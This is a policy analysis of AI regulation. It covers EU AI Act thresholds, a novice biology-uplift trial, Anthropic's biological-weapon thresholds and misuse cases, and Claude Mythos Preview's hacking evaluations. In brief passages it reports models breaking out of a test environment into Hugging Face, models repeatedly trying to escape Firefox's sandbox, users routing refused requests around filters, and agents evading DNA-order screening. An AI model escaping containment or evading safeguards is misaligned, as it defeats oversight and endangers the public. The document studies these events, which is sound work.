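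Suppose a company uses one language model, with the same weights, for three jobs. When the model summarises meeting notes, the high-risk rules do not apply. When it sorts job applications into folders by date, the company can probably rely on the exception for narrow tasks. When it ranks the applicants, the system is high-risk, and its provider must manage the risks throughout the system's life, test it before sale against measures chosen in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

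This method suits harm that companies do openly in the course of business, but it is much less useful against sabotage. For example, Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply, but not AI that helps someone attack that supply, because no provider would declare that as the intended purpose. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only in the areas already listed.

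The two newest bans come closest to the system view. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the law only if the system's purpose is to produce such images, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result that requires no significant technical changes. A user breaks the law only by using the system to produce them. A provider may therefore be able to make an unlawful image generator lawful without changing its weights, for example by filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

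### Models with systemic risk

The model rules define a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if its training used at least 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, although a model can meet these criteria and not qualify, or qualify without meeting them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

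The Act imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, and legislators did not name a level of skill in hacking or virology at which a model becomes dangerous. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of covered models may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. In principle, a model could leave the category because better ones had appeared, even if it could still do as much damage as before.

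Tests and benchmarks can show that a model has high-impact capabilities, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the compute threshold as the most concrete of the Act's criteria. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does. Some of these criteria describe the model, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Others describe its surroundings, such as the tools it has access to and the number of users, so even the part of the Act closest to the capability view draws on the system view. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users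 in the EU have access to the model.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has four duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or help with misuse. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

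The AI Act does not require a provider to get a licence before releasing a model. SB 1047 would have expressly forbidden releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk, but the Act has no such clause. The Commission can still ask a provider, under Article 93, to reduce a model's risk, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it.

The Act is less clear about models not yet on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 covers risks from development, and Article 52 can require notification before training ends. A developer might therefore dispute whether the Act applies to an accident during a laboratory test.

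### What training compute can tell a regulator

A developer can estimate most of a language model's training compute with one multiplication:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers count only those active parameters.

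A hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters needs 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations per training token, so it crosses the EU threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 36 trillion takes about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above it.

The Act presumes systemic risk for only one of the two versions, although users might struggle to tell them apart and nothing about the model suddenly becomes dangerous at the threshold. A developer could avoid the presumption by stopping at 33 trillion tokens. Because the Act counts cumulative compute, training the 30-trillion-token version further with another 14% of the original compute would take it over the threshold too.

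The estimate leaves out much of what determines a model's ability, as o1-mini showed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists more efficient algorithms, better data and new architectures as ways to improve a model without extra compute. In the example, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens that included many virology papers might be more worrying than one trained on 36 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training compute is an even poorer proxy for risk than tested capability.

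The threshold also becomes outdated as models advance. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* identified one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was officially reported to exceed 10^25 operations, and several others, including GPT-4, that exceeded it according to outside estimates. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, but its estimated training compute is still above the threshold. The legislators expected this problem. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an initial threshold that officials adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

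The main reply is that compute is easy to estimate early. Before training starts, the developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, and a regulator can check the estimate against the cost, duration and energy use of the training run. Capability tests need a working model and people who know how to test it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends compute as an "initial filter" for further scrutiny and some precautions, and praises the Act for using it mainly in this way.

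This defence is persuasive as long as a mistaken classification is easy to correct. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its provider has to do some testing and paperwork, and can ask the Commission for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious. Its provider must report high-impact capabilities if tests reveal them, which creates the incentive not to look for them that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. If the provider doesn't report the model, the Commission has to find it. The filter works only if officials also look for dangerous models below the threshold.

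### Enforcement and the order of the deadlines

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The table uses the dates in Osborne Clarke's text and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Date | Rules for uses | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Commission can enforce the duties |
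| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans on sexual imagery | |
| 2 August 2027 | | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III | |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products | |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers and test the models itself. Providers that breach the model rules can be fined up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies that break the new bans on sexual imagery can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is therefore higher for forbidden uses than for breaches of the model rules.

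The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents model providers, so he probably has direct knowledge of the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reported in October that officials were still reviewing replies and that the requests did not establish any breach. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider or found one in breach by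 early December 2026.

Some EU politicians consider this too passive. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab 48.

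The original Act already scheduled the model rules a year before most of the high-risk rules, and the first bans on uses came earlier still, so the order of the deadlines is weak evidence that legislators now regard models as a more urgent danger than high-risk uses. The gap grew in 2026 for practical reasons. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until technical standards and other compliance tools were available, but that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. National regulators were late as well. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, which were due the previous August.

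The model rules were easier to put into effect because one office in Brussels can supervise a few dozen companies and ask them about models they built themselves. The high-risk rules involve hospitals, schools, employers and banks in 27 countries, each with its own authorities. This difference is a practical argument for regulating developers, even if models are harmless until someone uses them.

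The delay still leaves some people with less protection. The developer of a general-purpose model must already document it, but a company that uses the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants does not have the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. Until then, an applicant the tool unfairly rejects must rely on discrimination and data-protection law, because the developer's tests for systemic risk were not meant to find biased hiring decisions.

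## Biological weapons: whether test scores become real ability

SB 1047 would have made developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and the EU's AI Act already requires such tests for the most capable models. Both measures rest on the assumption that a test can show what people could do with a model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In a laboratory experiment that summer, biologists tried to check the assumption by giving o3 and similar models to people with almost no laboratory experience. About one in twenty completed the main sequence of tasks, no better than a group with only the internet.

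### From exam questions to laboratory work

Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model's biological abilities. Researchers ask the model questions, for example about why an experiment failed, and compare its answers with experts' answers. *BioTIER* (2026) mentions one set that biologists vetted to ensure that a web search would not answer the questions. A high score means that the model can give correct information when an expert has written the question, but an untrained person may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

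In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge how much its answers would help. They can follow up on a worrying answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, but the result depends on the judgement of a few people. In an outside review of one of Anthropic's assessments from September 2026, MCNAIR warns that the assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

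In planning studies, people write a plan with a model's help and experts then mark it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared the developer's new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the study had few participants, and one participant's result was far from the others, so whether the models give uplift remains uncertain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the study could not measure practical skill either.

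Models help novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study with eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A similar gain in laboratory work would strongly support the capability view. To test for one, researchers have to randomly assign people to do laboratory work with or without a model and compare how many in each group succeed.

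### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

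Staff gave everyone safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no scientific instructions. Participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The trial therefore came close to measuring how much the models themselves could help a novice, rather than how much help the developers' filtered products would give.

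The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. They stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The middle three formed the core series of steps, and before the trial began the team registered completion of all three as its main outcome.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The table gives the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a figure above 1 means the model group did better.

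| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (three middle tasks) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That result deserves some caution because it excludes people who dropped out, and the team tested several tasks without correcting for the higher chance that one would look significant by luck.

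The models seem to have helped people more with starting the tasks than with finishing them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the cell task, model users succeeded about six days sooner on average.

In the chat logs, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for looking after cells, but the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which may help explain why the gains were small. People who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what careful technique looks like. By the end, the people with models thought less of them than they had in the second week, while the people without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

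### What the results can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result is very uncertain. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The confidence interval is wide enough that models could have cut a novice's chance of success to a quarter of what it was without them, or multiplied it by 2.6. Measured as a difference in success rates, as in the formula for added harm, the uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9.

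Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

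The team also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with a language model would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any improvement was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after the trial, but several other versions of it gave similar pooled estimates.

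The interval is wide enough to include a small hindrance, no effect, or a success rate more than twice as high. But if the statistical model is roughly right, mid-2025 language models did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task under these conditions. It would also be wrong to multiply 1.4 by itself for every step of a longer project. For the core sequence as a whole, the same analysis gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

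The limit of 2.62 applies only to the conditions of the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants attempt each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and combine the steps, and a model might help more or less with that than with the tasks in the trial. An attacker could also ask a trained friend for help, which the participants could not do. The team warns against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

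The best evidence on novices is also about models that are well behind the frontier. The newest ones in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in its last weeks, and developers had released several successors by the time the results came out in February 2026. METR notes that studies this thorough often don't fit into commercial release cycles. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from that year. Reflection reported in November that its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

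### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a trial like this. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explained in its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in practice replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

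Adding safeguards because tests show an ability, before anyone has misused it, follows the capability view. But both definitions also depend on who is using the model. The same answer might greatly help an engineering graduate and be useless to a virologist, or the reverse.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

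These statements don't contradict the trial. Anthropic was judging newer models, and it "treats" them as having CB-1 abilities as a precaution, without claiming to have watched novices succeed. A company that waited for laboratory proof before taking precautions would have released the model in the meantime. Still, the developer is judging its own products, and if MCNAIR is right, its judgements rest partly on so few experts that they could miss a serious danger as easily as exaggerate one.

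### Why experts may gain more

Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained biologist can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. A novice given the wrong list of materials may simply order them. The biologist can also do the manual work, which is hard to learn from text. This could explain why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers. The trial could not test this idea because nearly all its participants were beginners. On the cell task, those with more experience did not benefit more or less from the models.

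Experts also need less help with work they already know, so they may gain most from a model outside their specialty. A team with a laboratory, money and four of the five kinds of expertise it needs could use a model in place of the fifth. CB-2 is meant to cover this case.

The same ratio can also mean very different amounts of added harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project and a trained team has a 20% chance, and that a model multiplies both by 1.4. The novice gains 0.4 percentage points and the team gains 8, so 20 novices would add as many successes as one team. Whether novices or trained teams account for more of the added harm depends on how many of each would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

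### The misuse Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm or that an attack was imminent. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation.

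In one case Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its service. After Anthropic closed the accounts, the platform's operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

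In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous animal virus. The filters limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help.

The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic had placed Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2 in July. The filter let the work through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved toxins that also have medical uses. The filter allowed most of that work because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons.

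The cases are good evidence that trained scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Using it to write a grant application in an hour saves time, but the experiments may turn out the same. The cases are also unusual. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

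Openly malicious requests are easier to deal with. Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. A model can refuse such a request without any information about the person making it. A grant application contains little evidence of the user's intent, much like the harmless-looking phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

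Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot block harmful research while allowing beneficial research, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. So a company that starts from capability thresholds ends up wanting rules based on who the user is. Anthropic already runs such programmes, so it has experience with them but also an interest in recommending them.

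### Controlling materials and laboratories instead

People who hold the application view can use the same evidence to argue against restricting models. The participants in the trial had a laboratory, free materials and eight weeks, and 94% of them still failed to complete the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, and few people want to kill others. If materials, skill and intent are the bottleneck, governments should concentrate on those. They could require companies that make custom DNA to check orders and customers, and require laboratories to control who works with dangerous organisms. Such rules would also hinder attackers who never use AI, and would leave students and vaccine researchers free to ask a model about biology.

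The usual reply is that these controls have gaps. Checks on DNA orders work only if the companies carry them out and the buyer cannot disguise the order. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks, including evading such checks, and every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. This result has the same limits as other test scores, but it suggests that AI could weaken one of the controls meant to make restrictions on AI unnecessary. Laboratory rules work only if the government wants to enforce them. In some of Anthropic's cases the state supported the research, so the authority that would inspect the laboratory might also be paying for the work.

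The shortage of skill may not last either. Hong and colleagues say their results may not hold once developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

The reply also concerns the size of the possible harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the uplift, which is what one would expect on the application view. But doubling a small chance of a very large disaster still matters. If there were a one in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that killed a million people (invented figures), the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and doubling the chance would add another 1,000. The forecast is an opinion rather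 than a measurement, and forecasters had already overestimated the models in the 2025 trial.

The evidence on bottlenecks supports controlling DNA orders and laboratories, but it is a poor reason to leave models uncontrolled. An attacker who needs both a model's help and a DNA order has to get past two sets of checks, and the second still works if the first fails. Restrictions on models mostly burden legitimate biologists, which is harder to justify if a refused user can switch to another model. In Anthropic's first case, the filter worked, but the platform's operator then sent similar questions to other companies' models. A rule that applied to every developer would make that harder, though not for anyone who had downloaded a capable model and could run it without a filter.

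## A model withheld for its hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking ability is easier to test than biological ability. A researcher can give a model a copy of real software, leave it running overnight and then check whether it has found a way to break in. Anthropic was acting on the capability view when it announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not offer its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model had done so well in tests of this kind. Selected organisations would get access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before models of similar ability became widely available.

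### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview took a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

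*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. The team put each program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote up anything it confirmed. To keep many copies from finding the same flaw, the team assigned each copy a different file, starting with the files Claude had ranked most likely to contain one. A final copy then threw out findings that were real but trivial. For OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

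The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

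Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. If that is typical, novices get far more help from a model with hacking than novices got in the 2025 biology trial, because the model does the practical work as well as explaining it. But this is an anecdote, with no count of failures and no comparison group.

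Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws. A developer therefore cannot easily leave the ability out. The ability also poses a problem for laws based on intended purpose, such as the EU's rules on high-risk systems, because hacking was not a stated purpose of the model.

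Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, extended the project to about 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements.

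Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details to keep attackers from using them. It did publish hashes, short codes computed from the text of each report. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its code, and a match confirms that the company had that exact text in April, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

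### A simulated attack on an undefended network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most informative outside test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

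Those exercises test one skill at a time. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish all 32.

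In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | No |
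| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No |

Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had finished it. Both versions had the same name, and AISI points out that a model can gain ability between releases. A law that requires a test only when a new model comes out could miss such a change.

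The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The attacker starts inside the network, so the test does not measure how often a model could break in from outside. The network has no staff watching it and no defensive software, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had obtained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

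Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack. Only 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the attacks that now succeed would still get through. If the chance per step were 1%, about 72% would. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model does not try to avoid detection, so it could overstate how many attacks defenders would stop. Attackers can also try many networks and exploit the weakest.

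AISI's test may understate the danger because it limited the number of tokens the model could use. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its budget rose towards 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger budget. A capability threshold based on such a test would have to specify the budget, the starting access and the target's defences.

### What Mozilla found, and how

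Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the best evidence from real software. Its April release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including flaws from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 that month, compared with its usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

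These figures are more convincing than Anthropic's totals because the people who maintain the software examined and repaired the flaws. Mozilla also published a sample of the reports earlier than it normally would. But a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. The 181 exploits in Anthropic's experiment had the same limit, since by Mozilla's account a flaw in the JavaScript engine gives control only inside the sandbox. According to Mozilla's logs, the models also tried many times to escape by a route that the company had closed in an earlier redesign, and every attempt failed.

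The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found all the bugs. The model therefore contributed speed and volume. That still increases what most attackers can do, because they do not employ an elite researcher.

It is less clear how much credit belongs to the model. Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, attributes 22 fixes in an earlier release to Opus 4.6. In a May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic noted that 271 was more than ten times as many. But Mozilla had also changed its tools. After receiving the first reports from Anthropic in February, its engineers built a harness, software that assigns copies of a model to particular files, lets them write and run tests, and discards reports that they cannot reproduce. The engineers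 also built a system around the harness to remove duplicates and get fixes to users. With this harness, even Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of unknown flaws.

Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better techniques. It has not published a count for the two models on the same files with the same harness, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. Other experiments vary one thing at a time. Anthropic repeated the same Firefox task with a different model, and the number of exploits rose from 2 to 181. AISI gave the same model a larger token budget, and it completed more steps.

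Sceptics who attribute the hacking ability to the system around the model are therefore partly right. This is a weaker argument for releasing the model, though, because attackers can write that software themselves, and the model is the part a developer can still withhold. Mozilla says its first instructions to the models were very simple, and it advises other projects to start the same way.

### Could a smaller model have done it?

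Withholding a model achieves little if a cheap one can do the same work. In May 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he described as just as good, although it needed more help from the person using it.

What a test shows depends heavily on the kind of help it gives the model. Some tests hand a model the few lines of code that contain a known flaw and ask what is wrong with them. If a model below the frontier answers correctly, then recognising the flaw does not require a frontier model, but the result does not show that the model could have found those lines in a large program. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, most of the money went on runs that did not find the famous flaw, and a tester who supplies the right code has already done the searching.

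Such a test must also include code without the flaw. In a hypothetical example, a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a small model recognises a flaw 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. Checking the whole program would probably find the flaw but also produce about 500 false alarms, which would do a maintainer more harm than good. A harness could fix this by running each suspicious piece of code and keeping only the reports where the code crashes, but the model would then have to write a test that triggers the flaw, which is harder than pointing it out.

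None of this shows whether the small model could write an exploit or carry out a long attack. When AISI tested open-weight models on whole tasks, one matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower exercises but only the older Opus 4.5 on its simulated networks. That put the model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. So the claim that others can do what Mythos Preview did is partly true, but a few months' delay is worth having if defenders use it to repair their software.

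### Marketing, missing details and disputed severity

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model had reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was real, according to Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 more vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old. All 18 were of medium or low severity, so the episode shows that the model can miss many flaws in a carefully maintained program, but not that it misses the worst ones.

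Anthropic also seems to have overstated how serious its findings were. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts had reviewed 198 findings and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of cases. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%, though they judged 90.6% to be real flaws. Garrity later found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude had placed 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers had placed 51.3% there.

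Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's own records. He also found that those records were inconsistent, with 421 patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard and 202 on its detailed list. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, and his complaint is about how the findings were reported.

Schneier (2026) made a similar complaint in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", since almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy while a flaw remains unpatched, but that secrecy also makes the company's most important claims the hardest to check.

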